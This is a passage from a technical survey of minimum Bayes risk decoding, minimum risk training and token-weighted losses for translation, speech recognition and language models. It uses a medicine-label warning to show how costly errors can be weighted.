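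Some metrics give a different score when the candidate and the reference swap places. In *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) used this difference to get more information from a single metric. They split the usual calculation into four parts, which cover both directions of the comparison and how plausible each sentence is on its own, and gave each part an adjustable weight. When they chose weights on one year's English–German test and applied them to the next year's, the chrF score rose only from 50.05 to 50.18. They report automatic scores but no human evaluation. A metric's two directions also need not match the two kinds of harm in the label example, where dropping a warning is worse than adding one.

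### Back to speech recognition

MBR decoding was used early in speech recognition, but beam search remains the usual method. Jinnai (2025), in *Re-evaluating Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Automated Speech Recognition Tasks*, compared the two using Whisper and several other models, with BLEU as the utility function. On clear recordings of people reading books aloud, Whisper large-v3 had a word error rate of 3.6% with beam search and 2.9% with MBR decoding, or 3.1% with only four samples. With added background noise as loud as the speech, MBR decoding reduced the error rate on the first 1,000 recordings from about 8.1% to 5.7%.

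On recordings of meetings, also with added noise, MBR decoding raised the word error rate from 38.0% to 56.8%. The increase was concentrated in utterances of fewer than six words, many of them fillers such as "yeah" and "hmm". If the samples for such an utterance are "yeah", "yes" and "yep", they have no words in common, so every pair gets a BLEU score of zero and the program has no basis for choosing between them. Short utterances can be important, for instance when a patient answers yes or no to a doctor's question.

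Better selection could still reduce errors a lot. In a test on 1,000 of the clear recordings, beam search had an error rate of 4.2% and MBR decoding 3.3%. Always picking the best of the 64 samples would have given an error rate of 1.3%, so MBR decoding achieved about a third of the possible improvement over beam search.

Jinnai did not measure how often Whisper invented text. MBR decoding might remove some of the inventions that Koenecke and colleagues found, because those changed from run to run, and a sentence that appears in only a few samples usually scores badly against the rest. But as Jinnai points out, MBR decoding picks an output near the center of the model's own outputs, so it won't correct an error that most of the samples share.

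### Answers to open questions

Translations of one sentence tend to resemble each other, but good answers to a question may not. *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli, 2025) describes a prompt that asks a customer service model to help with a faulty router by giving either troubleshooting steps or an email requesting a replacement, but not both. Some samples give steps and others give an email. Standard MBR decoding chose a response that mixed the two, because that response was fairly similar to all the other samples.

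To measure the problem, they built 3,000 sets of responses that differed in purpose, emotion or format, then checked whether the response MBR decoding chose was also the best one within its own group, for example the best of the lists. This was true for 36% of the sets with BERTScore, which compares words by their vector representations, and 48% with BLEURT.

Eikema and colleagues propose three remedies. The first groups the responses and runs MBR decoding only within the largest group. The second gives more weight to comparisons between responses of the same kind. The third gives a fixed low score to every pair whose similarity falls below a threshold. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions for chatbots, this threshold raised the share of single-turn answers that beat GPT-4o's from 76.3% to 90.0%, a gain of 11 questions. On follow-up questions the share fell from 71.3% to 70.0%.

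These results are weak evidence that the answers improved, and no evidence that harmful errors became less common. The judge was another language model, which rated a 13-billion-parameter model's answers above GPT-4o's most of the time even before the change. The researchers acknowledge that such judges can favor longer responses. The threshold also makes it harder to grade errors by severity, because it gives a dangerous contradiction the same score as a harmless change of subject.

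Another option is to use a language model as the utility function. According to Eikema and colleagues, Wu and colleagues did this for instruction following in 2025 and got strong results. Unlike BLEU, a language model could in principle follow a written description of which errors are serious. But it would also have to detect the errors, and it could rate wrong answers highly if it shared a misconception with the model that wrote them.

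Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann (2026), in *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty*, convert each sample into a simpler form that suits the task, such as a set of items, and calculate the best answer in that form instead of comparing texts. If missing and wrong items are penalized equally, the best answer contains every item that appears in at least half of the samples, even if the model never produced that exact set. For example, suppose a model is asked which oceans border the United States, and its three samples are "Pacific", "Atlantic" and "Indian". No item appears in at least half of the samples, so the method returns an empty set.

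The experiments used 20 samples per question from four open models. On questions with several correct answers, Gemma 3 4B averaged 0.89 missing or wrong items per question with beam search. Choosing the best sample reduced this to 0.84, and calculating an answer from the samples instead of choosing one reduced it to 0.73. For questions with a single answer, the method amounts to choosing the most common response, and it made almost no difference.

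The same calculation can treat some errors as worse than others. Suppose a program is listing drugs that interact dangerously with a prescription, and leaving one out is nine times as bad as adding one needlessly. The program should then include any drug that appears in more than 10% of the samples. Tomov and colleagues did not test this. An overconfident model may name a dangerous drug in too few samples for the rule to include it.

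The lowest expected cost also helps identify outputs that need checking. In the label example, even the best candidate has an expected cost of 11.40, which is a good reason to show the label to a human translator. Tomov and colleagues also tested this use and found that, on four of their five kinds of task, expected cost predicted answer quality better than the other uncertainty measures they tried.

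### Computing cost

Basic MBR decoding with $N$ samples takes about $GN + UN^2$ work, where $G$ is the work to generate one output and $U$ is the work to make one comparison. Beam search takes about $GB$, where $B$ is the number of partial sentences it keeps. With the 128 samples that Kovacs and colleagues used, MBR decoding requires 16,384 comparisons per source text for a single metric, and combining metrics multiplies that number.

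Much of this computation is avoidable. Eikema and Aziz needed 164,025 comparisons to score 405 candidates against each other, but only 100,500 to score 1,005 candidates against 100 samples, which also gave better translations. They also propose using a fast metric to discard most of the candidates and a slower one to choose among the rest. Jinnai suggests starting with a few samples and doubling the number until the chosen output stops changing. For many of the simpler forms that Tomov and colleagues use, the computation grows only in proportion to the number of samples.

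MBR decoding takes the most computation when the utility function is itself a large language model, which would have to make 900 comparisons per answer with 30 samples. Wu and colleagues therefore used distillation, which trains a model to approximate a computationally intensive calculation. Developers can also train the text-generating model on outputs chosen by MBR decoding, so that the comparisons happen during training instead of each time someone uses the model.

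## Can a model be trained directly to lower the expected cost of its errors?

Minimum risk training does this. For each training example, a program samples several outputs from the model, uses a cost function to compare each one with the reference, and adjusts the parameters so that the costlier outputs become less likely. The quantity it lowers is

$$R(\theta) = \sum_{(x,y^*)} \sum_{y} P_\theta(y \mid x)\, C(y, y^*)$$

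Here $\theta$ are the model's parameters, $y^*$ is the reference for input $x$, and $y$ ranges over everything the model might output. MBR decoding averages over the sentences that might be right, because no reference is available when the model is in use. During training the reference is available, so the average is over the model's possible outputs instead.

### The gradient

Suppose the reference for the medicine label in the previous section is "Do not take with alcohol". The model gives this sentence a probability of 0.40, and its cost is 0. The paraphrase "Don't take with alcohol" has a probability of 0.15 and a cost of 1, while "Take with alcohol" has a probability of 0.45 and a cost of 25. The expected cost is therefore 11.40. If the model had one score per sentence and a softmax turned the scores into probabilities, the derivative of the expected cost with respect to each score would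 be p(c − 11.40), where p is the sentence's probability and c is its cost.

| Output | Probability | Cost | Derivative of likelihood loss | Derivative of expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Do not take with alcohol" | 0.40 | 0 | −0.60 | −4.56 |
| "Don't take with alcohol" | 0.15 | 1 | +0.15 | −1.56 |
| "Take with alcohol" | 0.45 | 25 | +0.45 | +6.12 |

Training moves each score in the direction opposite to its derivative. Likelihood training lowers the scores of both sentences that differ from the reference. Minimum risk training lowers the score of the reversed warning but raises that of the paraphrase, because the paraphrase has a lower cost than the model's average output. The paraphrase starts to lose probability only once the average cost falls below the paraphrase's own cost of 1.

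A real model builds sentences token by token and has too many possible outputs to list. But since $\nabla P = P\,\nabla \ln P$, the gradient for one example is itself an average over the model's outputs:

$$\nabla R = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_\theta}\big[\,C(y,y^*)\,\nabla \ln P_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

A program can estimate the gradient of the expected cost from samples. *Minimum Word Error Rate Training for Attention-based Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Prabhavalkar, Sainath and colleagues, 2017) also subtracts the samples' average cost from each sample's cost. This makes the estimates less noisy without changing the direction of the expected gradient. Training then makes samples with above-average cost less likely and those with below-average cost more likely.

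Training a model directly to lower the expected cost of its errors is policy-gradient reinforcement learning, with the model as the policy, its output as the action and the negative cost as the reward. RLHF can use the same calculation with a reward model's score in place of a fixed cost function. The cost function only has to return a number for each output, so it can be a count of wrong words, a translation metric or a person's rating.

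Sampling also limits what the model can learn. If all the samples contain the same wrong dose, they have the same cost and the parameters don't change, however high that cost is. A dangerous output with a probability of 1% appears among four samples only about 4% of the time. Raising its cost makes the resulting updates larger but no more frequent.

With minimum risk training, the model also loses the calibrated probabilities that the cost rule relies on. In the earlier example, where sentences need "not" 10% of the time, a model that writes "not" with probability $p$ has an expected cost of $1.8p + 2.5(1-p)$, which is lowest when $p$ is 1. A fully trained model would always write "not", and nobody could recover the 10% from its output.

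### Error counts in speech recognition

Speech researchers used such objectives early. *Minimum Phone Error and I-Smoothing for Improved Discriminative Training* (Povey and Woodland, 2002) introduced training that lowers a smoothed count of wrong words or wrong phones, the individual sounds of speech. A related objective, state-level minimum Bayes risk (sMBR), counts errors in the smaller units into which a recognizer divides each phone. *Improved discriminative training using phone lattices* (Zheng and Stolcke, 2005) reported that similar training cut the word error rate on telephone conversations by about 8% to 12% of its earlier value.

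Counting errors in the training objective may contribute little to the improvement. *Sequence-discriminative Training of Deep Neural Networks* (Veselý, Ghoshal and colleagues, 2013) compared minimum phone error and sMBR with objectives based on maximum mutual information (MMI), using 300 hours of telephone speech. MMI raises the probability of the correct transcript relative to its competitors and, in its basic form, does not count errors. All these objectives reduced the word error rate, by 7–9% on average compared with cross-entropy training, and Veselý and colleagues saw little difference between them.

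*Purely sequence-trained neural networks for ASR based on lattice-free MMI* reports a similar result. Across five tasks, a newer version of MMI cut the word error rate by about 11.5% compared with cross-entropy, and further training with sMBR cut it by only another 2.5%. Most of the improvement seems to come from training on whole utterances instead of one short slice of sound at a time.

Prabhavalkar and colleagues applied minimum word error rate training to recognizers that consist of a single neural network. They started from models already trained with cross-entropy and used about 15 million Google voice searches. When they trained on random samples of the model's transcripts, the expected number of errors fell by about half, but the word error rate of the system's output rose. The system produces its output with beam search, which keeps only the most probable continuations. Random samples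 include many improbable ones, so the model was improving on transcripts that the system would never have output.

The researchers then replaced the random samples with the four best transcripts from beam search. On the test set, one model's word error rate fell from 8.1% to 7.5%, and another's from 7.2% to 6.9%. They had to keep a small amount of the cross-entropy loss to stabilize training. *Recent Advances in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition* (2021) reports that such gains are generally smaller in end-to-end systems than in older systems built from separate parts, possibly because cross-entropy training of end-to-end systems already works on whole sequences.

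### Making important words cost more

All of these objectives weight errors of the same type equally. In *A New ASR Evaluation Measure and Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding*, Nanjo and Kawahara (2005) proposed a keyword error rate that weights some words more than others. They used it to choose transcripts, not to train the recognizer, but their results show what can happen when errors are weighted this way.

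In a follow-up, *Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding considering Word Significance for Information Retrieval System*, Nanjo, Misu and Kawahara (2005) tested 499 spoken questions to a search system for Microsoft support documents. They gave more weight to words likely to matter for the search. Compared with choosing the most probable transcript, their method reduced the weighted error rate from 25.88% to 25.35% but raised the ordinary word error rate from 19.27% to 20.31%. The share of questions for which the system found the right document rose from 60.5% to 61.7%. When they minimized the ordinary word error rate instead, that rate fell to 18.68%, but the share of successful searches fell to 60.1%.

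The model therefore got better at the important words and worse at others, and search results improved slightly. The gain of 1.2 percentage points amounts to only six questions, though, so it may be due to chance. The researchers combined two sets of weights, and one of them, used alone, gave slightly worse search results than no weights.

*Improving Proper Noun Recognition in End-to-End ASR* (Peyser, Sainath and Pundak, 2020) gives errors on proper nouns more weight in training. A speech recognizer may transcribe "Directions to Beaumont" as "Directions to Walmart", which is only one wrong word but sends the driver to the wrong place. The paper modifies minimum word error rate training by multiplying a transcript's term in the loss by a constant $\lambda$ if the transcript misses a proper noun. The table shows word error rates on real voice searches and on three sets of synthetic speech full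 of names.

| Multiplier $\lambda$ | Voice search | Contacts | Songs | Apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6% | 22.7% | 11.0% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 5.5% | 22.1% | 10.7% | 7.1% |
| 10 | 5.7% | 22.3% | 10.8% | 7.4% |
| 100 | 6.1% | 23.0% | 11.8% | 8.1% |

A multiplier of 3 improved accuracy on names without reducing it on other words. At 10, accuracy on the name sets was still better than with no multiplier, but accuracy on ordinary searches was slightly worse. At 100, accuracy fell on all four sets, including those the weighting should have helped. Peyser and colleagues suggest that too much weight on names dilutes the loss from other errors.

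The formula may be another reason. It subtracts the average number of errors from each transcript's count before multiplying by $\lambda$. Suppose the only two candidates are "Directions to Walmart", which has one error, the wrong name, and "Direction two Beaumont", which has two errors but the right name. The average is 1.5, so the first gets −0.5 and the second +0.5. Multiplying the first by 3 gives −1.5, which rewards the transcript with the wrong name even more instead of penalizing it. If the multiplication came before the subtraction, the costs would be 3 and 2, and training would favor the transcript with the right name. It is unclear how often such cases arose in the experiment.

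Peyser and colleagues also tried adding mistakes that the model might not produce by itself, which addresses the problem of dangerous errors that rarely appear among the samples. They took candidate transcripts with the right name, swapped the name for a similar-sounding one and added the altered transcripts to the list. The word error rate on songs fell from 11.0% to 10.2%, the best result for that set, but on voice searches it rose from 5.6% to 5.8%. The gain on songs came from very common words, not the rare names the method was meant to help.

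Researchers still have no accepted way to choose the weights. *Semantic-WER* (2021), which proposes a weighted score for evaluating transcripts, lets the weight of a wrong entity range from 1 to the number of entities in the utterance. *KeyASRBench* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether an entity error should count 2, 5 or 10 times as much as a wrong filler word across uses such as subtitles, finance and car controls. It avoids choosing weights by scoring only whether the selected key phrases are right.

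### Gains in translation

In 2003, Franz Och introduced minimum error rate training for translation systems, which at the time computed a weighted sum of a few component scores. His method chose the weights according to the errors in the resulting translations. *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2015) extended the idea to all the parameters of a neural network.

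They drew up to 100 samples per sentence, added the reference and removed duplicates. They then replaced the model's probabilities with

$$Q(y \mid x) = \frac{P(y \mid x)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{y' \in S} P(y' \mid x)^{\alpha}}$$

where $S$ is the set of candidates and $\alpha$ controls how strongly $Q$ favors the likely ones. They set $\alpha$ to 0.005, which makes $Q$ almost flat. A candidate 1,000 times as probable as another gets only 3.5% more weight, so training pays attention to unlikely candidates too.

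When the cost was based on BLEU, scores on five Chinese–English test sets rose by 5 to 7.2 points. English–French and English–German improved by only about 1.5 points. Shen and colleagues suggest that Chinese–English gained more because it had four references per sentence and because the two languages differ more. Two people compared translations of 100 Chinese sentences without knowing which system had produced them. They preferred the new system's translation about 54% of the time and the old one's about 23%.

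The choice of cost function made a large difference. When Shen and colleagues trained a model to minimize translation edit rate, the share of words an editor would have to change, that rate fell from 60.9% to 53.8%. But BLEU fell slightly, and NIST, another measure of overlap with the references, dropped from 8.26 to 6.02. A model can also learn to exploit flaws in a neural metric. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023) used minimum risk training to look for such flaws and found sentences that BLEURT scores highly almost regardless of the reference.

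Later gains were less impressive. According to *Neural Machine Translation*, a 2019 review of the field, stronger systems were difficult to improve with reinforcement learning. The review also mentions a 2016 study by Wu and colleagues in which BLEU scores improved but human raters saw no improvement.

### Fewer hallucinations on unfamiliar text

Wang and Sennrich (2020) report the result most relevant to consequential falsehoods in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*. They trained German–English models on medical text and tested them on four other kinds: computing, law, the Koran and film subtitles. They used likelihood training first, then fine-tuned the models with minimum risk training, using four samples per sentence and a loss of 1 minus a smoothed BLEU score.

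Two native German speakers rated the translations. A translation counted as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but its content was unrelated to the source. The researchers tested models with and without label smoothing, a common technique that discourages a model from putting all its probability on the reference token.

| Model | Hallucinations before | Hallucinations after | BLEU before | BLEU after |
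|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without label smoothing | 35% | 29% | 9.7 | 10.2 |
| With label smoothing | 33% | 26% | 11.2 | 12.0 |

Both reductions were statistically significant, with 500 translations rated for each system. On medical text, the models hallucinated only 1–2% of the time before minimum risk training, and the training barely changed their BLEU scores.

In one example, the source text was a verse from the Koran against listening to those who deny the truth. The likelihood-trained model translated it as "Do not drive or use machines", which could have come from a medicine leaflet. After minimum risk training, the output was "Do not apply to dleugner", which is bad English but at least contains a garbled form of the German word for "deniers". The raters judged it less fluent, so it could stop counting as a hallucination without being a good translation.

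The cost function in this experiment was based on BLEU, so it didn't measure the consequences of errors. Wang and Sennrich instead attribute the result to minimum risk training's use of the model's own outputs. In likelihood training, the model always predicts the next word from the reference's earlier words, but in deployment it must continue from its own, some of which may be wrong. This mismatch is called exposure bias. A model trained only on correct earlier words may rely on them too much and, after one wrong word, produce fluent text that doesn't reflect the source.

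To test this explanation, they measured the probabilities that the models assigned to correct translations and to random sentences from the medical data. After the first few words, the likelihood-trained model assigned about the same probability to both. Minimum risk training widened the gap in favor of the correct translations.

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, found further support in English–French models. They used a method that splits the influence on each predicted token between the source and the words already written. When they gave the models unrelated sentences to continue, the minimum risk model relied on the source more than the other models they compared. Randomly replacing 10% of the earlier output words during likelihood training also made a model rely more on the source, although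 this technique has no cost function. They did not count hallucinations, however.

In Wang and Sennrich's experiments, the decoding method affected hallucinations about as much as training did. Their main results used beam search with four partial sentences. With greedy decoding, which keeps only one, the likelihood-trained models hallucinated in 28% and 27% of cases, nearly the same as the 29% and 26% for minimum risk training with beam search. Combining minimum risk training with greedy decoding reduced hallucinations further, to 24% for both models. However, greedy decoding lowered BLEU scores by 0.6 to 0.8 points. The figures for greedy decoding come from only 200 translations per system.

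Training one model with BLEU costs and another with severity costs, using the same samples, would separate the two explanations. Wang and Sennrich did not run this comparison, so their result is good evidence for training on a model's own outputs but does not show whether grading errors by severity would help further.

In *Addressing Exposure Bias With Document Minimum Risk Training*, Saunders and Byrne (2020) fine-tuned translation models on abstracts of medical papers, again with a cost based on BLEU. The English side of the data often contained a title missing from the German side, which taught likelihood-trained models to skip titles or parts of them. For a test title about the effectiveness of compression garments in a study of elite canoeists, the likelihood-trained model left out the garments. The minimum risk model included them, but its German wording means that the study "led to"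 their effectiveness. This translation covers more of the title and would probably get a better overlap score, but it turns the subject of a study into a finding.

### Does the reward matter at all?

Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, questioned whether a model learns much from the cost function in such training. They fine-tuned a German–English model with policy gradients and a BLEU reward, and its score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they instead gave every output a reward of 1, regardless of quality, the score rose almost as much, to 30.72.

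Their explanation is that training mostly sharpens the model's existing preferences. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.9 and every reward is 1. Sampling that token raises its score by 0.1 units, and sampling any other token lowers it by 0.9. The changes cancel out on average, but nine steps in ten make the likely token more likely. A sharper distribution can raise BLEU by itself.

In simulations with a vocabulary of 30,715 tokens, the best token became the most probable within 100,000 steps only if it started as the second most probable. If it started below fourth place, its probability hardly rose even after a million steps. In the researchers' real translation model, when the correct token was not already the most probable, it ranked fourth or lower about half the time.

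Choshen and colleagues also proved that the version of minimum risk training that uses the renormalized distribution $Q$ does not minimize the true expected cost. In their counterexample, the best value of the model's only parameter is 0.25, but training settles at about 0.295. If these problems were general, assigning a high cost to a reversed warning would achieve little, because training would mostly make the model's most probable outputs even more probable.

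Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, replied with experiments in two settings. In one, the reward came from the same data the model had already trained on. In the other, the model had trained on a different kind of text, so the reward contained new information. The table shows BLEU scores with a beam size of five.

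| Training | Familiar data | New kind of text |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| Policy gradient, BLEU reward | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| Same, with average reward subtracted | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training, five samples | 34.68 | 27.08 |

No method gained much on familiar data, which may explain why a constant reward had looked as good as a real one. On the new kind of text, real rewards helped a lot and constant rewards did not help. Subtracting the average reward allows an update to lower the probability of a bad output, instead of just raising it less than that of a good one. Kiegeland and Kreutzer also found that sampling unlikely outputs more often moved more correct tokens out of the lowest ranks.

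The reply shows that rewards can matter, but it does not remove the sampling problem. Kiegeland and Kreutzer agree that these methods would fail if training started from a random model, which would never produce a translation worth rewarding. Ordinary fine-tuning on the references also did better on the new kind of text, reaching 29.38. Rewards are most useful when a person or program can score an output but nobody has written the right one. References also don't show which departures from them are serious. Severity costs could add that information, but neither study tested them.

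### Training on the choices of MBR decoding

Developers can also lower expected cost without policy gradients. In *MBR and QE Finetuning* (2023), Finkelstein and Freitag sampled many translations of each source sentence, selected one by MBR decoding with a neural metric, and fine-tuned the model on it with ordinary cross-entropy. The model then gave better translations with a fast decoding method, even when it had learned from its own samples. When a stronger language model supplied the translations, fine-tuning on them worked better than fine-tuning on human references.

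Training a model on the outputs of MBR decoding applies MetaCost's relabeling to sentences. In the medicine label example, the model originally preferred "Take with alcohol", but MBR decoding would make "Do not take with alcohol" the new target. The costs determine the target, but the loss still treats every other sentence as equally wrong.

Yang and colleagues (2024) used DPO instead, in *Direct Preference Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. They ranked a model's samples by expected utility and paired better samples with worse ones. The fine-tuned model achieved gains similar to MBR decoding's without the extra computation, and training needed only a small set of source sentences, with no translations.

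DPO's loss has no term for how wrong the rejected output is, so a pair contrasting the two correct wordings of the label counts as much as a pair contrasting a correct wording with the reversed warning. A developer who wants severity to matter would have to choose pairs with large differences or change the loss.

Both methods also inherit the weaknesses of MBR decoding. Unlike minimum risk training, they have no real reference, which could expose an error that most of the samples share. If the metric misses wrong numbers, as Amrhein and Sennrich found with COMET, the model may learn to write more of them, and a faster decoder will then reproduce them even without the metric.

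### Use in recent systems

In speech recognition, *Non-Intrusive Automatic Speech Recognition Refinement* (2025) describes minimum word error training as a fine-tuning stage that usually follows the main training. It counts every word error equally. Beam search, which Jinnai describes as current practice, does not weight some errors more heavily than others either.

Developers of translation models have moved further towards learned rewards. Tencent used reinforcement learning to train Hunyuan-MT, a family of translation models released in 2025, with rewards that include scores from XCOMET and a large language model. It added a separate reward for translating key terms correctly, because a score for overall quality can miss an error in a single important word.

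## What happens when some words count more in the likelihood loss?

A developer can also give important words more influence without sampling or scoring any outputs, by multiplying those words' terms in the ordinary likelihood loss. Yu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Entropy Calibration*, write the general form, for one training text, as

$$L = -\sum_{t} w_t \ln p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability the model gives to the reference token at position $t$, and $w_t$ is that token's weight. Standard training sets every weight to 1. The weighted version needs only the reference text and adds very little computation.

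### What a weighted model learns

Suppose that in some context the token $v$ comes next with true probability $q(v)$, has the weight $w(v)$ and gets the probability $p(v)$ from the model. The average loss in that context is

$$-\sum_v w(v)\,q(v)\,\ln p(v)$$

At the lowest point, moving a little probability from one token to another cannot reduce the loss, so the derivative $-w(v)q(v)/p(v)$ must be the same for every token. Since the probabilities sum to one, this gives

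$$p(v) = \frac{w(v)\,q(v)}{\sum_u w(u)\,q(u)}$$

If the weight depends only on the context, it cancels out, and a model with enough capacity and data would still learn the true probabilities. This holds even if a developer counts every word in a medical document ten times, for example. For a model that cannot learn everything, context weights influence which contexts it learns best.

Weighting particular reference tokens does change the solution, as the example weights of Zadrozny, Langford and Abe did. If "not" has a weight of 12.5 and every other word has a weight of 1, a true probability of 10% for "not" again becomes a learned probability of 58%, so greedy decoding writes "not".

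Sampling uses the distorted probability directly, and the result can be worse than with no weights. The table shows the average penalty in two kinds of context, using the earlier penalties of 25 for a missing "not" and 2 for a needless one.

| True probability of "not" | Learned probability | Sampling, no weights | Sampling, weighted | Greedy, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 58% | 2.43 | 2.09 | 1.80 |
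| 1% | 11% | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.25 |

In the second row, sampling now adds a false "not" to about 11% of the sentences, up from 1%, and the average penalty rises by two thirds. Making "not" more likely reduces the average penalty of sampling only in contexts where the true probability of "not" is above 7.4%, the same threshold as in the cost rule. But the weight makes "not" more likely wherever it is possible, including the many contexts where it would rarely be right.

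### One weight cannot grade the wrong answers

With two possible outputs, there is only one way to be wrong, so a weight on the right answer can fully describe how bad the error is. With more outputs, some errors can be worse than others, and a weight on the right answer can't distinguish between them. If the reference is "stop", a weight of 12.5 multiplies the downward push on both "quit" and "keep" by 12.5. The loss still depends only on the probability of "stop".

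A developer might instead put high weights on all the words that are dangerous to confuse. "Stop" and "keep" would both need one, because either can be a harmful replacement for the other. Suppose both get 12.5 and "quit" gets 1, in the earlier context where writers use "stop" 60 times in 100, "quit" 38 times and "keep" twice. The model would learn probabilities of 92% for "stop", 5% for "quit" and 3% for "keep". The harmless synonym loses most of its probability, while the reversal becomes more likely than it was. The ratio of "stop" to "keep" stays at 30 to 1 because their equal weights cancel, so the weighting does nothing to separate them.

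Token weights supply only one number per right answer, so they can't set a separate penalty for each wrong answer given in its place, as a cost matrix does. To do that, the loss needs a term that acts directly on the wrong words. Unlikelihood training, for example, lowers the probability of text marked as an error.

### Weights can fade as training continues

The formula for the optimum also assumes that the data leave the model uncertain. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, studied networks that can fit their training data perfectly. They trained classifiers to tell cats from dogs and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the class weights strongly affected the share of test images labeled as dogs, but after 1,000 passes through the data, that share no longer followed the weights. On average, 82%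 of the differently weighted models agreed on a test image's label, while models with the same class weights but different random starting points agreed 78% of the time. The 82% figure comes from majority votes over nine runs, which makes agreement more likely, but the class weights still had little lasting influence.

This happens because a network that already classifies every training example correctly can keep lowering cross-entropy by scaling up its scores. The loss on an example then shrinks exponentially with its margin, the amount by which the right answer's score exceeds the next highest. Giving an example a weight of 256 raises its loss as much as reducing its margin by ln 256, or about 5.5, and this fixed amount matters less as the margins grow.

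Byrd and Lipton saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The most extreme weights took over 100 passes through the training data to lose their effect, while developers typically fine-tune BERT for three or four. L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters, preserved some of the weights' effect, but dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not. Removing examples of one class worked where reducing their weight had failed, even though the classical theory of cost-sensitive learning treats the two as equivalent.

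Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) proved in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* that, for linear models that can separate the classes perfectly, weights change how fast training approaches its final decision boundary but not where that boundary lies. The approach is slow, since their bound on the remaining distance is inversely proportional to the logarithm of the number of steps, and halving the bound therefore requires squaring that number. When the classes overlap, weights permanently affect the part of the solution that depends on the overlapping examples. Weights also continue to have an effect if training stops early or uses strong regularization.

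The second case is closer to how language models usually learn in pretraining. "The patient should" may come before "stop" in one document and "keep" in another, and a model that sees each document once has little chance to memorize which word follows in which document. In *Rho-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) tracked the loss of individual tokens in held-out text while a 1.1-billion-parameter model trained on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web pages. The loss stayed high throughout for 11% of the tokens and rose for another 12%. Weights should therefore keep their influence in pretraining, although Xu and colleagues proved this only for linear models and neither study tested a model that writes text.

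Fine-tuning on a small dataset is riskier, because a model trained on the same examples many times may fit nearly all of them. The effective weight then depends on when training stops. A developer who sets a weight of 12.5 to match a ratio of harms could end up with a model that acts as if the ratio were 3. The developer would have to test the finished model to find out.

### Rare words and useful words

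Most published token weights measure something other than the harm of an error. The simplest measure is rarity. Li, Larson and Leach (2026), in *Rebalancing Token Importance in Language Models with TF-IDF Weighted Cross-Entropy Loss*, borrowed a formula from search engines. Before scaling the weights to average 1, they compute

$$w = \text{tf} \times \left(\ln\frac{1+N}{1+\text{df}} + 1\right)$$

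where tf is the number of times a token occurs in its own sequence, $N$ is the number of recent sequences in a buffer, and df is how many of those contain the token.

The aim was to stop models from copying their training text word for word. The researchers took 100 passages from Wikipedia, repeated each ten times among 20,000 other sequences, and fine-tuned five models on the mixture. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters unchanged. When they later gave the models the beginning of a passage, the longest span that matched the original was on average 14% shorter than with the standard loss. These spans were already short, and for the largest model the average fell from 3.9 tokens to 3.2. When the researchers trained all the parameters of a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the average fell by 58%, from 8.3 tokens to 3.5, and the longest copied span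 fell from 128 to 18.

They report no meaningful drop in the models' usefulness, but the share of exactly right answers on a reading test fell by 0.3 to 1.4 percentage points in all six comparisons.

Rarity weighting probably works against the word "not". Suppose the buffer holds 128 sequences. A drug name that occurs once in the whole buffer has a weight of 5.2 before scaling. If "not" occurs once in a sequence and appears in 80 sequences overall, its weight is 1.5. If "the" occurs 12 times in a sequence and appears in all of them, its weight is 12, because the formula uses the raw count. The method is supposed to reduce the influence of words like "the", but this formula reduces the influence of "not" more, because "not" appears in many texts and is seldom repeated within one. In a context where "not" has a true probability of 10% and all its competitors are as rare as the drug name, the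 model would learn a probability of only 3%. Even a program that applied the cost rule afterwards would leave the word out.

The drug name may not get its high weight either. Li, Larson and Leach point out that a rare word can be split into several tokens that are each common.

Lin and colleagues measured how useful each token is for a chosen purpose. They trained a reference model on half a billion tokens of high-quality mathematical text. They then ran the main model on a much larger collection of web pages, but trained it only on the tokens where its loss exceeded the reference model's by the most. This amounts to a weight of 1 for the top 60% or 70% of tokens and 0 for the rest. The method usually excludes misprints, which both models predict poorly, and keeps steps in a proof that only the reference model predicts well.

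With this selection, a 1.1-billion-parameter model averaged 38.1% accuracy on nine mathematics tests, compared with 21.6% under standard training. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 66.2%, compared with 55.8%. In principle, a second model trained on drug labels would favor the tokens that such labels make predictable, which might include doses and warnings, but Lin and colleagues did not try anything of this kind.

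### Weights based on the model's own confidence

Other methods compute the weight from the probability $p$ that the model currently gives the reference token. Focal loss, which Tsung-Yi Lin and colleagues proposed in 2017 for finding objects in images, uses the weight $(1-p)^\gamma$ to concentrate on difficult cases. With $\gamma = 2$, a token with probability 0.1 gets 81 times the weight of one with probability 0.9.

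Dynamic fine-tuning, introduced by Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) in *On the Generalization of SFT*, does the opposite. It multiplies each token's loss by $p$, the probability the model gives that token, treated as a constant. The slope of $-\ln p$ is $-1/p$, so standard training responds most strongly to the tokens with the lowest probability. Multiplying by $p$ cancels the $1/p$ factor.

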